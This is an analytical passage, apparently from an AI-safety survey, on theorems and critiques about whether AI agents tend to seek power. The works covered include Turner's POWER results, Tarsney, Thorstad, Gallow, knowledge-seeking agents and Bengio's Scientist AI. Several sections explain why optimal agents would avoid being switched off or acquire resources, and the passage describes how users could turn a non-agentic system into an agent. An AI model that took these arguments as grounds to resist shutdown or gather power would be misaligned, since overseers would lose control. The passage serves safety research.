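POWER depends on which goals go into the average. If the only goal is to stay in one particular dead end, that dead end has the highest POWER. To make claims about goals in general, Turner and colleagues compare each distribution of reward functions with all its relabellings, which assign the same rewards to different states. A claim holds for "most" reward functions if, in every such family, at least as many relabellings support it as oppose it.

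A goal with reward 1 in one of the fork's eight places and 0 in the other seven has eight relabellings, one for each place. A far-sighted agent goes left in four of them but goes right in only two, and it waits in one. In the eighth, the reward is in the hall, where the agent can't stay, so its long-run average reward is zero whatever it does.

The proof that this works for every reward function swaps the rewards of the two rooms with those of two of the dead ends. If a reward function makes right better than left, the best room beats all four dead ends. After the swap, that high reward is in a dead end, so left is better. Swapping again restores the original rewards, so no two reward functions share a partner. Every reward function that favors right is therefore matched with a different one that favors left. The extra reward functions that favor left are those whose highest reward is in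 one of the two dead ends not involved in the swap.

Turner and colleagues have one result of this kind that holds for every discount rate. If the options after action a contain a relabelled copy of the options after action a′, and the agent can't return to its starting state after a′, then a seeks at least as much POWER as a′ for most reward distributions. If the agent can also enter the two regions only through these actions or equivalent ones, then a is at least as likely to be optimal. The fork doesn't meet the condition on copies, because an agent that goes right can settle in the first room at once, while the hall only leads on to other places. For an agent that cares only about the next step, the two directions are equally likely to be optimal.

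Theorem 6.13, their main result, tolerates such differences on the way by considering only agents that maximise average reward over an unlimited future. It replaces visit counts with recurrent state distributions, which give the long-run share of time that the agent spends in each state. RSD(s) is the set of those available from s, and RSDₙ𝒹(s) contains only those that are strictly best for some reward function. Let D and D′ be two subsets of RSD(s). The theorem has two conditions:

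- D contains a copy of D′. Some relabelling φ, which swaps pairs of states and leaves the rest alone, turns every member of D′ into a member of D.
- No distribution in D or D′ shares a state with any distribution in RSDₙ𝒹(s) that lies outside both sets.

Then, for most relabellings of any distribution of reward functions, some member of D is at least as likely to be optimal as some member of D′. If D also contains a member of RSDₙ𝒹(s) outside the copy of D′, the reverse statement is false.

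On the fork, D is the set of four ways to settle in a dead end and D′ is the set of two ways to settle in a room. The copy maps the rooms to two of the dead ends. The only other undominated distribution is waiting at the junction, which shares no state with either set, so both conditions hold. The reverse fails because there are four dead ends and only two rooms.

The best-known consequence is that most reward functions make it optimal to avoid being switched off. This holds if the model represents being off as a single state that the agent can never leave, and the agent could otherwise settle in at least two other places. Most reward functions then favour one of those places over staying off, and an agent that is off can't reach them. In the video game Pac-Man, most reward functions on the game's states make it optimal not to run straight into a ghost, although most of them are unrelated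 to the normal score. The result is about where agents end up, so a robot that maximises average reward tends not to idle forever at one particular spot in a room, but may well pass through it.

Optimality does not by definition imply seeking POWER. Turner and colleagues give an example where one action leads to a state with POWER 3/4, from which three endings can be reached, and another leads to a state with POWER 2/3, from which only two of the three can be reached. With uniform random rewards, the second action is optimal with probability 2/3, because going to the more powerful state first is a detour for most goals. When the two actions lead to separate sets of endings and one set contains a copy of the other, the action that leads to more POWER is also more likely to be optimal.

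The theorems also need a finite set of states that the agent can see completely, and irregular randomness can destroy the exact copies they rely on. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that far-sighted optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. They add that their results don't prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power.

### Agents that are not optimal

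Hardly any real agents follow optimal policies, and *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that the counting argument doesn't require them to. The paper considers any procedure that takes an adjustable setting θ, such as a reward function or a number, and chooses between two sets of outcomes, A and B. The procedure is retargetable from A to B if some fixed relabelling turns every setting that favours A into one that favours B. If so, among settings that relabellings can turn into one another, at least as many favour B as favour A.

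They also measure how strong the tendency is. If n different relabellings each turn every setting that favours A into an allowed setting that favours B, and no two relabellings ever produce the same setting, then at least n times as many settings favour B as favour A. In their Pac-Man example, the outcomes are death, a cherry and an apple, with utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Death has the highest utility in two of the six orders and a survival outcome does in the other four, so n is 2.

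A procedure that picks one of the three outcomes at random also passes the test, since it survives two times in three. So does a procedure that dies when its setting is 1 and survives when it is anything from 2 to 6, though it pursues no goal. A procedure that always chooses death fails. The theorem therefore covers far more than goal-directed agents, but for the same reason it does little to explain why an agent would end up in the larger set. A random chooser tends to end up there only because that set contains more outcomes.

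The share of settings that keep an agent alive depends heavily on what the settings can redirect. Turner and Tadepalli discuss a hypothetical version of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player starts on a platform with five actions and dies unless it first climbs down. If rewards attach to first actions, most settings kill the player, because four of the five actions lead to death. But if rewards attach to much later states of the game, most settings keep the player alive, because a living player can reach many more screens.

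They also argue that better learning algorithms are easier to redirect. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, never learns to leave the first room of the game, so rewarding it for objects elsewhere cannot make it leave. An algorithm that explores three more rooms can find a sword as well as the key in the first room. If it stays because the key is worth more, swapping the two values makes it leave to get the sword. Turner and Tadepalli expect that sufficiently capable agents will likewise be redirectable towards outcomes that require power in the real world, but they call this speculation.

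### Power as a larger set of lotteries

The theorems for Markov models assume that the agent maximises a sum of rewards over time, or at least that its choices depend on how an adjustable setting divides outcomes into two groups. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) uses decision trees instead. A tree has points where the agent chooses, points where chance determines what happens next, and final outcomes. Each strategy leads to a lottery, which assigns a probability to each outcome. L(t) is the set of lotteries available to an agent at the start of tree t, and the agent has more power when this set is larger.

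Tarsney assumes the agent maximises the expected value of some utility function over outcomes. Since nobody knows which one, he draws it at random, subject to three conditions. Every relabelling of the utilities is equally likely, no region of possible utility functions has zero probability, and the agent almost certainly doesn't value all outcomes equally. A "larger" set can mean four things, and the guarantee differs for each.

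| How t offers more power than t′ | What a random agent does, given the choice |
|---|---|
| L(t) contains all of L(t′) and more | Picks t more often than t′ |
| L(t′) lies inside L(t), away from its boundary | Picks t with probability 1 |
| L(t) contains a relabelled copy of L(t′) and more | Picks t at least as often as t′ |
| A relabelled copy of L(t′) lies inside L(t), away from its boundary | Picks t more often than t′ |

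The guarantee holds with probability 1 because the agent can improve on any lottery it would choose from the smaller set by moving a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more. The new lottery is still in the larger set, because the original was not at that set's boundary. Such an agent would also accept a small risk of a bad outcome to get into the stronger position.

Tarsney's counterexample shows that the weak guarantee in the third row is not just a limit of the proof. Going up gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down gives a choice between probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and probabilities of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Swapping outcomes 1 and 2 turns the lottery for going up into the first of the two for going down, so going down offers more power. But the agent goes up whenever it prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2, and down whenever it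 prefers 2 to 1, so the two choices are equally likely. The extra lottery only helps agents that would have gone down without it.

On the fork, the left branch allows every lottery over four dead ends and the right branch every lottery over two rooms. Neither set contains the other, so only the versions that allow relabelling can rank them. The relabelled copy of the right-hand set lies on the boundary of the left-hand set, and Tarsney's result guarantees only that a random agent goes left at least as often as right. With independent random utilities, it goes left two times in three, because four of the six endings are there. This calculation treats the place where the agent ends up as the outcome. If each route over the next three steps counts as an outcome instead, the right branch has eight outcomes and the left has four, and the agent goes right two times in three. The results of the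 power theorems, like those of the empowerment measures, therefore depend on which of the two ways we count futures.

Tarsney uses these results to support several familiar claims of instrumental convergence. If an agent that survives can always do nothing, and doing nothing brings about the same lottery as being destroyed, then surviving leaves the agent with every lottery that destruction would, and usually more. Free information can only enlarge the set of available lotteries, because the agent can ignore what it learns. The argument applies less exactly to money, energy and computing power, since no resource helps with every possible end.

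However, he thinks that exact containment rarely if ever occurs in real choices, because most actions rule out something that others allow. He also proves that no ranking of all decision trees by power can predict which option a random agent is more likely to choose. Suppose there are four outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. In another, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that is happy with every outcome except one gets an expected utility of 1 from the first position and 5/6 from the second. An agent that wants only one particular outcome gets 1/3 from the first and 1/2 from the second. Which position counts as more powerful therefore depends on whether agents tend to be satisfied by many outcomes or only a few.

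Absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, avoids this problem because no agent could do better without it, whatever its utility function. Near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney concludes that his results are more informative about AI systems with a good chance of dominating everyone else than about systems in a world where even the strongest can't hope to dominate, and where seeking power is risky and means giving up other things they want.

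### From counting goals to predicting behaviour

Designers don't choose goals at random, and "most reward functions" may not resemble the ones that training produces. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this. Their method counts every relabelling of a reward function equally, although some are much more likely to occur than others, and designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They reply that it may still be hard to specify one that gives no incentive for harmful power-seeking. Turner and Tadepalli add that a trained agent may not be pursuing its reward function at all, because reward shapes the agent during training without necessarily becoming its goal.

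Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, illustrates the point with an agent that values being shut down at 3 and every other state at 2 or less. Most ways of shuffling these values would make it avoid shutdown, but, he writes, "this agent maximizes her values and not involutions thereof," where an involution is a relabelling that swaps pairs of states. He compares this to his own preference for helping an old lady across the street over robbing her. The two values are easy to swap on paper, but he could not easily have turned out to prefer robbing her. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of possible crimes increases the number of shufflings that favour crime, but it doesn't make him more likely to commit one.

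Thorstad cites language models as evidence that training narrows the possibilities. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research if told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it rejected the idea for sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model could recognise a monstrous plan when he described it, but it is much weaker evidence about the goals of a system that makes its own plans over long periods. His main argument doesn't depend on the test, though. Turning a count of goals into a forecast requires a probability for each goal, which the theorems don't provide. Tarsney accepts this and gives no argument that the goals of future AI systems will be anything close to random, but he thinks that even a 50/50 chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about.

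A second problem is that the count depends on how the model divides the world into states. Thorstad imagines replacing the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave, where it does something harmless such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorems imply that most reward functions favour going in. Thorstad sees two possible replies, and neither helps the original argument. If agents would go to Dreamland, designers have an easy way to make them safe. If a sophisticated agent would treat all the sheep-counting states as much the same, then the number of states is not a good guide to which states agents will pursue, and the argument about shutdown loses its support.

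Turner and Tadepalli's example with the key and the sword suggests a partial solution. The reward depends on which items the player holds, and the relabelling swaps the values of items instead of screens. Adding a thousand screens with the same items would not change the count, and Dreamland would again count as one outcome if all its states shared the same features. But someone then has to decide which features matter to agents, and that is again a question about the agents' goals.

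Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, grants that an agent's desires are random and still finds much less convergence than the usual list of instrumental goals suggests. He asks whether an ideally rational agent choosing among n acts would be more than 1/n likely to choose a particular one. He finds a bias towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping one's present desires, and towards acts that allow more choices later, but not towards survival, self-improvement or acquiring resources as such. For example, an agent asked to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would deliver it later if it stopped to develop advanced technology first.

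Gallow also distinguishes the claim that power would be useful from the claim that it's rational to pursue it. Being a billionaire would probably help him achieve his aims, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because the money isn't worth the time. Tarsney's theorems partly answer this, because they concern choices between positions and imply that some agents will give something up to reach a stronger one. But they don't show how much an agent would give up, which is what matters in the billionaire case.

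The two philosophers seem to disagree about survival. Tarsney's argument assumes that a living agent can bring about everything that its death would. But an agent that wants to be dead, or wants the electricity it uses to go to someone else, can't get that by staying alive and doing nothing. If such goals are as likely as their opposites, a single choice between living and dying has no built-in bias. The bias towards survival comes from the further choices that a living agent has, so it depends on how many there are and whether any of them lead to something the agent wants more.

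Thorstad's last objection is that even if agents usually pursue some power, the argument that AI will cause a catastrophe depends on them pursuing enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money helps with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An agent that avoids shutdown or takes the branch with more options could be doing so to save the whales. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know when POWER-seeking by one agent reduces the power of others. Under Tarsney's definition, one agent can gain power without reducing anyone else's. He describes a group of friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that any of them could get any toppings by asking, which gives each of them absolute power over the pizza. They can't all have absolute power if they want different toppings and won't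 give way, and Tarsney leaves open when a gain in power for one agent has to be a loss for another.

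## The view that seeking knowledge leads to seeking power

Thorstad's objection to the power theorems was that nobody picks an AI's goals at random. Designers might well pick knowledge as a goal. In *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, Yusuke Hayashi and Koichi Takahashi argue that curiosity alone can produce power-seeking. If so, an agent that only wants to find things out is not an exception to instrumental convergence, even though it seems to have no use for money or influence. Their informal argument, about what a learner needs, is much stronger than their mathematical one.

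### Measuring what an agent learns

Suppose an agent is unsure about some feature of the world, θ, and has a probability for each value that θ could take. It is considering an action a, which will lead to an observation O. The information gain of the action is the mutual information between the unknown feature and the observation:

IG(a) = I(θ ; O | a) = H(θ) − H(θ | O, a)

This is the agent's present uncertainty about θ minus the uncertainty it expects to have left after seeing O. By symmetry, this equals

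IG(a) = H(O | a) − H(O | θ, a)

Here the gain is the unpredictability of the observation, minus the part that would remain even for someone who already knew θ.

For example, an agent can flip a coin that is equally likely to be fair or two-headed. Heads comes up with probability 3/4, so the result has an entropy of 0.81 bits. If the agent knew which coin it had, the entropy would be 1 bit for the fair coin and 0 for the two-headed one, or 0.5 bits on average. The information gain is the difference, 0.31 bits. The first formula gives the same answer. The agent starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about which coin it has. Tails proves that the coin is fair, and heads raises the probability that it is two-headed to 2/3, which leaves 0.92 bits of uncertainty. The expected gain is therefore 1 − 3/4 × 0.92 = 0.31 bits.

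| Coin | Unpredictability of the next flip | Information gain |
|---|---|---|
| Known to be two-headed | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Known to be fair | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Fair or two-headed, equally likely | 0.81 bits | 0.31 bits |

The information gains from successive flips add up, unlike the empowerment scores of successive steps. The expected total is 0.55 bits after two flips, 0.72 after three and 0.90 after five. It can never exceed 1 bit, because the agent started with only 1 bit of uncertainty.

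Empowerment is the mutual information between an agent's actions and its observations, while information gain is the mutual information between its observations and a fact about the world that it doesn't choose. An agent that can only flip a coin of unknown bias has no empowerment, but it still learns about the bias. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) also distinguishes the two, describing information gain as a reward for curiosity about how the world works and empowerment as a drive to control it.

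### Agents whose only reward is knowledge

The theory of agents whose only goal is learning grew out of AIXI, a theoretical agent defined by Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could simulate and gives simpler ones a higher prior probability. It updates these probabilities as evidence comes in and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it exactly, so researchers use it as an ideal to compare other agents with.

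AIXI depends on a reward signal that something outside the agent has to supply. Orseau's *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011) proposed an agent that needs no such signal and whose goal is to explore its world entirely. He placed it halfway between AIXI and Solomonoff induction, which AIXI uses to make predictions but which takes no actions itself.

Orseau's entropy-seeking agent favours futures that its current beliefs make improbable. Its score is the expected value of −log ξ, where ξ is the probability that its mixture of environments assigns to what it sees. This works well in a deterministic world, where observations are fully predictable once the true environment is known, so H(O | θ, a) is zero and entropy equals information gain. In a world with real chance, the agent gets distracted by noise, as *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) points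 out. As the table shows, an entropy-seeking agent would rather flip the coin it knows to be fair than the one it's unsure about, and it could flip the fair coin forever without learning anything.

Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, replaced entropy with information gain. Let w(ν) be the agent's initial probability for environment ν, and w(ν | h) its probability after a history h of actions and observations. The agent chooses the policy that maximises

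E[ Σ_ν w(ν | h) log₂( w(ν | h) / w(ν) ) ]

for the history up to its horizon. The sum measures how far the evidence has moved the agent's beliefs. In the coin example it is 0.08 bits after heads and 1 bit after tails, and the average over the two is again 0.31.

Orseau and colleagues proved that this agent learns to predict the consequences even of actions it doesn't take. AIXI can fail to do this, because it can settle into a routine and become very good at predicting the results while knowing nothing about the alternatives. Jan Leike's thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains why knowledge-seeking agents do better. An agent that wants reward has to decide when to stop exploring and collect it, whereas a knowledge-seeking agent only has to explore.

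Orseau and colleagues' agent also ignores noise and avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. Avoiding traps looks like concern for its own future, although the agent gets no reward for surviving. Its formula leads it to avoid traps because it would have little or nothing left to learn in one.

A knowledge-seeking agent can only avoid the traps that its beliefs lead it to expect, though. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier result implying that an agent guaranteed to end up behaving optimally in any environment is certain to die. Such an agent has to keep trying things to be sure of missing nothing, and in a dangerous world one of those things is fatal.

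### What a learner needs

The informal argument is that learning requires a working agent, instruments, and access to something still unknown. An agent that expects to keep learning for a long time has a reason to secure all three.

An agent that is switched off loses whatever it would have learned afterwards. How much it learns at each step depends on its instruments. If it sees the coin through a camera that reports the wrong side one time in four, the information gain of the first flip falls from 0.31 bits to 0.05. After many flips of the same coin, the agent learns almost nothing from another flip, even with a perfect camera, so it has to study something else to keep learning.

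How much preparation is worthwhile depends on the horizon. Suppose the agent could take three steps to fetch the key to a store full of similar coins. If it has five steps in all, it should ignore the store, because five flips of the coin at hand give 0.90 bits, while fetching the key leaves time for only two flips, which give about 0.6. If it has seven steps, it should fetch the key, because flipping four different coins once each gives 1.25 bits, and the first coin can never give more than 1. On a much longer horizon, the same calculation could favour building laboratories, buying computers, or preventing people from interfering with the work.

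Hayashi and Takahashi make this argument in a LessWrong post that summarises *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*. They write that an AI devoted to scientific truth might look harmless and still try to secure more experimental equipment and computing power to have more actions available.

This argument is instrumental convergence with knowledge as the final goal, and like Tarsney's theorems, it doesn't show how much the agent would give up for power. Unlike agents with many other goals, a knowledge-seeking agent can also run out of things to gain. An agent curious only about one coin can gain at most 1 bit and soon has no reason to fetch anything, but an agent curious about which of all computable environments it inhabits will practically never run out of things to learn. So the argument is strongest for an agent with broad curiosity and a long horizon, which is also the kind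 of automated scientist people most want.

### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes building Scientist AI, a powerful AI that understands the world without pursuing goals in it. The proposal fails if every system that seeks understanding also seeks power. Bengio and colleagues take this danger seriously. They list control over one's environment, including the humans in it, and knowledge of it among the instrumental goals that almost any agent would have.

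They answer that a system can have understanding without acting to get it. Scientist AI has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the data, each with a probability, and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions. The inference machine receives a question and a possible answer, and returns the probability that the answer is correct. It keeps no memory between questions. If someone reported that one flip of the coin had landed heads and asked whether the coin was two-headed, the correct output would be 2/3. Someone could also ask for the probability of each result of the next flip, given each type of coin, and work out that another flip would be informative. The system would not flip the coin, and nothing in its training would reward it for getting someone else to do so.

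Bengio and colleagues support this with an account of agency with three pillars: intelligence (the ability to acquire and use knowledge), affordances (the actions open to a system) and goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others). They think dangerous agency requires all three. By their definition of goal-directedness, a classifier trained only to give accurate probabilities has no goal, but one whose training artificially counts one class double does have a preference. A language model that has only learned to predict human text has no goal either, though developers usually give it one with further training.

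The knowledge-seeking agents of Orseau and colleagues fail this test because they prefer the futures that will teach them most. Scientist AI should pass it. Its training objective is fixed independently of its interactions with the world and has a single best solution, the correct probability for each question given the theories and data. A system at that optimum cannot distort an answer to get someone to build it a bigger telescope, because the distorted answer would be less accurate. More data would sharpen its probabilities, but it gains nothing by asking for data.

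The proposal is more vulnerable in practice, where systems don't fully meet this ideal. Bengio and colleagues concede that a trained network will only approximate the optimum, so its answers may deviate somewhat from the optimal ones. Predictions can also affect what they predict. For example, a published election forecast may change how people vote. They therefore suggest asking the system about an imagined world in which it doesn't exist or has no influence.

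A more direct problem is that users could turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking what someone with a certain goal would do next, carrying out the answer, and reporting the result. If the goal were to learn as much as possible, this loop would be a knowledge-seeking agent, even though the system itself has no goals. Bengio and colleagues describe this loop for goals in general. They propose that a second copy of Scientist AI estimate the probability that an answer would lead to harm and withhold the answer if that probability is too high. They require this guardrail to be at least as capable as the system it checks, and they add that technical measures won't be enough without laws and international agreements.

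The informal argument and the proposal are therefore compatible, because the argument applies to systems that choose actions in order to learn, and Bengio and colleagues are trying to build a system that doesn't choose actions. Whether it stays that way depends partly on its users.

### From a penalty to an empowerment bonus

Hayashi and Takahashi's mathematical argument would make the connection between curiosity and power much tighter. They claim that power-seeking is a direct consequence of an agent's inner motivation and not only a means to some further end. The argument concerns Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues designed as an alternative to AIXI. AIXI plans by searching through every possible sequence of actions. Self-AIXI predicts its own behaviour instead. It keeps a mixture ζ of candidate policies and gives more weight to the ones that have predicted its own past actions well:

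ζ(a | h) = Σ_π ω(π | h) π(a | h)

Here h is the history so far and ω(π | h) is the weight of policy π. For each action a, the agent estimates Q(h, a), the reward it would collect by taking a now and following the mixture afterwards, and it takes the action with the highest estimate. This choice is at least as good as the mixture's average, and as the mixture learns to predict it, the estimates improve. Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI's expected reward approaches AIXI's under certain assumptions, including that the agent's own policy is among the candidates.

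Hayashi and Takahashi add a penalty to the rule. Their agent takes the action that maximises

Q(h, a) − λ ln( π*(a | h) / ζ(a | h) )

where π* is the optimal policy and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 0, this is the agent that Catt and colleagues defined. Averaged over the actions of the optimal policy, the logarithm becomes the Kullback–Leibler divergence D(π* ‖ ζ) between the optimal policy and the mixture.

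Next they bring in empowerment. With z for the agent's next k actions and h′ for the history that results, it is the maximum of

I(z ; h′) = E[ ln p(z | h′) − ln p(z | h) ]

The term p(z | h′) is the probability that the agent took actions z, judged with hindsight from what happened. As in the decoder method of Mohamed and Rezende, the variational version replaces this with a guess q(z | h′) and gives a lower bound. Hayashi and Takahashi then express both hindsight probabilities as products of policies:

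p(z | h′) = π*(a₁ | h₀) π*(a₂ | h₁) ⋯ π*(aₖ | hₖ₋₁)

q(z | h′) = ζ(a₁ | h₀) ζ(a₂ | h₁) ⋯ ζ(aₖ | hₖ₋₁)

Each hᵢ is the history just before action i + 1. The gap between empowerment and its lower bound now has the same form as the penalty in Self-AIXI:

variational empowerment = I(z ; h′) − Σ D(π* ‖ ζ)

In the final step, ζ approaches π* as the agent learns, and the penalty goes to zero. Hayashi and Takahashi take this to mean that variational empowerment reaches its maximum. They conclude that a universal AI maximises empowerment, and that this can explain why an agent would seek power even when doing so brings no immediate reward.

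### Testing the argument

The last step fails even if everything before it is correct. When the penalty goes to zero, the lower bound rises until it equals the mutual information. The mutual information doesn't change, and nothing in the equation moves the agent to a place where it is larger. Suppose the only reward in the fork with the four dead ends is in one of those dead ends. A good learner goes there and stays. Its mixture matches the optimal policy, the penalty is zero, and the bound is exact. Its empowerment is also zero, because nothing it does there makes a difference. Self-AIXI would converge to the least empowered position available, while its variational empowerment, as the equation defines it, would be at its maximum.

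Using products of policies for p(z | h′) is a more basic problem. A policy gives the probability of an action before its results are known, whereas p(z | h′) is the probability of the action given its results. Suppose the lamp ends up in the wrong state one time in ten and the agent sets the switch up or down equally often. The policy probability of "up" is 0.5, but once the lamp's state is known, the probability of the switch position that matches it is 0.9. The 0.53 bits of empowerment come from this difference. If the policy is used for p(z | h′), then for a single action p(z | h′) equals p(z | h), the logarithms cancel, and the mutual information is zero in every possible world.

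With several actions, the substitution leaves something else behind. The expression becomes

Σᵢ I(O₁…Oᵢ₋₁ ; Aᵢ | A₁…Aᵢ₋₁)

which is the directed information from observations to actions, or plasticity. The agent that raises one hand or the other to match a coin toss scores 1 bit on it without affecting the coin. So the quantity that Hayashi and Takahashi's substitution yields measures how much the agent responds to the world, which is the reverse of what empowerment measures.

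The claim that the penalty vanishes also needs more support. Catt and colleagues proved that the two agents' values converge, but policies can differ even when values agree. If going left and going right give equal reward, an agent that always goes right does as well as an optimal policy that always goes left, even though the divergence between them grows without limit. A penalty could break such ties in favour of the optimal policy, but a positive λ does the opposite in the rule as Hayashi and Takahashi print it. Suppose the optimal policy goes left with probability 0.9 and the mixture with probability 0.3. With λ = 1, the rule lowers the score of going left by 1.10 and raises the score of going right by 1.95. This is probably a slip, since their appendix describes the intended effect and at one point treats λ as negative, which would fix it. Even with that fix, the rule requires the agent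 to know the optimal policy it is supposed to be learning.

The equations for variational empowerment contain no information gain about the environment. They use the mutual information between the agent's actions and its history, and the unknown environment θ, which a curious agent wants to learn about, is not one of those two variables. Hayashi and Takahashi connect empowerment to curiosity only in words, when they call power-seeking a result of "empowerment maximization (i.e. curiosity-driven exploration)". They assume that the two are equivalent, which the paper needs to prove.

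They offer some support for this view through Active Inference, a theory from neuroscience in which agents act to minimise free energy. They split free energy into a prediction-error term and a regularisation term, identify the regularisation term with negative variational empowerment, and say that an agent that minimises free energy has a drive to reduce uncertainty. But the prediction-error term is the expected surprise of what the agent will see. Flipping the unknown coin has an expected surprise of 0.81 bits and leaving it on the table has none, so an agent that chose its actions to keep this term low would leave the coin alone, though a curious agent would flip it.

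A commenter on the LessWrong post welcomes this line of work for connecting power-seeking, reinforcement learning and variational inference, but doesn't examine the derivation. Hayashi and Takahashi's best answer comes from other parts of their paper. They describe their results as mainly conceptual and list strong assumptions, including unlimited computing power. They also point out that a practical agent can't explore by exhaustive planning as AIXI does, so its designers have to give it an explicit reason to explore. If the designers choose empowerment, and the agent selects its actions to increase the mutual information as well as to improve the guess, it will head for positions of high control. That is correct, and it doesn't depend on the disputed equations. But the agent seeks control because its designers rewarded control, so the result doesn't show that agents rewarded for knowledge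 would do the same.

The paper's illustration has the same limitation. An agent chooses between a region with many possible actions and partial knowledge, and a region with fewer actions and less information, when both offer the same short-term reward. According to the paper, an empowerment-seeking agent picks the first because it offers more chances to discover useful strategies. But the regions differ in both control and information, so the example can't show which of them attracts the agent. If the agent already fully understood the region with more control, a reward for empowerment and a reward for information gain would favor different regions.

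## Does more influence mean more ability to reach goals?

Cannell treated empowerment as a measure of power, as did Hayashi and Takahashi. Empowerment is defined without goals and POWER averages over them, but in the simplest cases the two rank states in the same order. Suppose nothing happens by chance, and in one step the agent can go to any of n places, where it then stays. Its empowerment is log₂ n bits at every horizon and, with uniform random rewards, its POWER is n/(n + 1), so both increase with n.

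| Places where the agent can settle | Empowerment | POWER |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 bits | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 bit | 0.67 |
| 4 | 2 bits | 0.80 |
| 32 | 5 bits | 0.97 |

On the fork, POWER is 4/5 in the hall and 2/3 in the first of the two connected rooms, so its ranking matches that of endpoint empowerment, not trajectory empowerment.

Empowerment and POWER agree only on the order, though, and that agreement breaks down when the agent has to gamble. Suppose one action leads to four places for certain, and another leads to either 32 places or a single dead end, with equal probability. Expected empowerment is 2 bits for the safe action and 2.5 for the gamble, while expected POWER is 0.80 for the safe action and 0.73 for the gamble. An agent would therefore gamble if it maximised expected empowerment, but not if it maximised expected POWER. Every doubling of the options adds a full bit of empowerment,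 but it adds little POWER when there are already many options, because the best of 64 random places is hardly better than the best of 32.

### When the horizon or the route matters

In an appendix, Turner and colleagues object that empowerment needs an arbitrary horizon, unrelated to how much the agent discounts the future. They give an environment where empowerment depends on whether the horizon is odd or even, so it doesn't converge as the horizon grows. The same happens in a hub with three side rooms if the agent must move at every step and each side room leads only back to the hub. After an odd number of steps, the agent can be in any of the three rooms, so its empowerment at the hub is 1.58 bits. After an even number, it is always back at the hub, so its empowerment is 0. POWER does converge here, to 5/8, because a far-sighted agent spends half its time in the best side room (worth 3/4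 on average) and half in the hub (worth 1/2).

Their other objection concerns choices that affect later choices. Suppose a traveller picks one of two stopovers and then flies to one of two cities. In the first network, the first stopover has a flight only to the first city, and the second only to the second city. In the second network, both stopovers have flights to both cities. Endpoint empowerment is 1 bit in both networks at every horizon, because there are always two places where the traveller could be. But a traveller who likes the first stopover and the second city can have both only in the second network. With uniformly distributed rewards and a discount rate γ of 1/2, POWER is 0.62 in the first network and 0.67 in the second. The gap closes as γ approaches 1, because the stopover then hardly matters.

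To fix this, Turner and colleagues suggest measuring the channel capacity from actions to the whole sequence of states, considering only policies that always take the same action in the same state. This gives 1 bit for the first network and 2 bits for the second. At the hub, it gives 1.58 bits at any horizon. On the fork, it gives 2 bits for the hall and 1.58 for the first room, where these policies produce only three sequences: stay, move once and stay, or alternate forever. Trajectory empowerment gives the rooms T bits because it also counts every irregular sequence.

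They still prefer POWER because they think a measure based on optimal value suits Markov decision processes better. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, likewise writes only that POWER "seems better" than empowerment. The repair fixes the cases in the appendix, so those cases are problems for the endpoint version, not for channel capacity in general. A harder problem is that every version gives all effects equal weight, whether or not anyone would want them.

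### Counting the goals within reach

Another way to measure power is to list possible goals and ask how likely the agent would be to attain each one if it tried. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose such a measure for AI systems whose purpose is to preserve the power of the people around them. A goal g is a set of states in which the goal is met. The capability C(s, g) is 1 if the current state s is in that set and 0 if the process has ended outside it. Otherwise,

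C(s, g) = γ E[ C(s′, g) ]

where s′ is the next state. C is therefore the probability of reaching the goal, discounted for delay. The expectation uses a model of how this person would behave if they had this goal, so it can allow for mistakes and wrong beliefs. Individual power adds up the capabilities:

I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ, summed over all goals g on the list

Heitzig and Potham derive this form from axioms. For example, adding an unreachable goal to the list must not change the score, and the scores of two unrelated situations must add up. The exponent ζ comes from an axiom that favours reliability. They hold that a choice between two certain outcomes gives more power than a choice between two coin tosses. Someone who can attain two goals for certain has 1 bit of individual power. With ζ = 1, someone who can attain four goals with probability 1/2 each also has 1 bit. With ζ = 2, the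 value they recommend, the second person has 0 bits.

The measure ranks choices differently from empowerment when people make mistakes. Suppose an AI decides how many options to put on a menu, and each option meets a different goal. The person picks the right one with probability e^β/(e^β + k − 1), where k is the number of options and β measures how reliably the person chooses. With β = 2 and ζ = 2, the measure is highest with six options, at 1.09 bits. With 100 options it falls to −1.05 bits, because the person would usually pick the wrong one. Empowerment instead rises from 2.58 bits with six options to 6.64 with 100.

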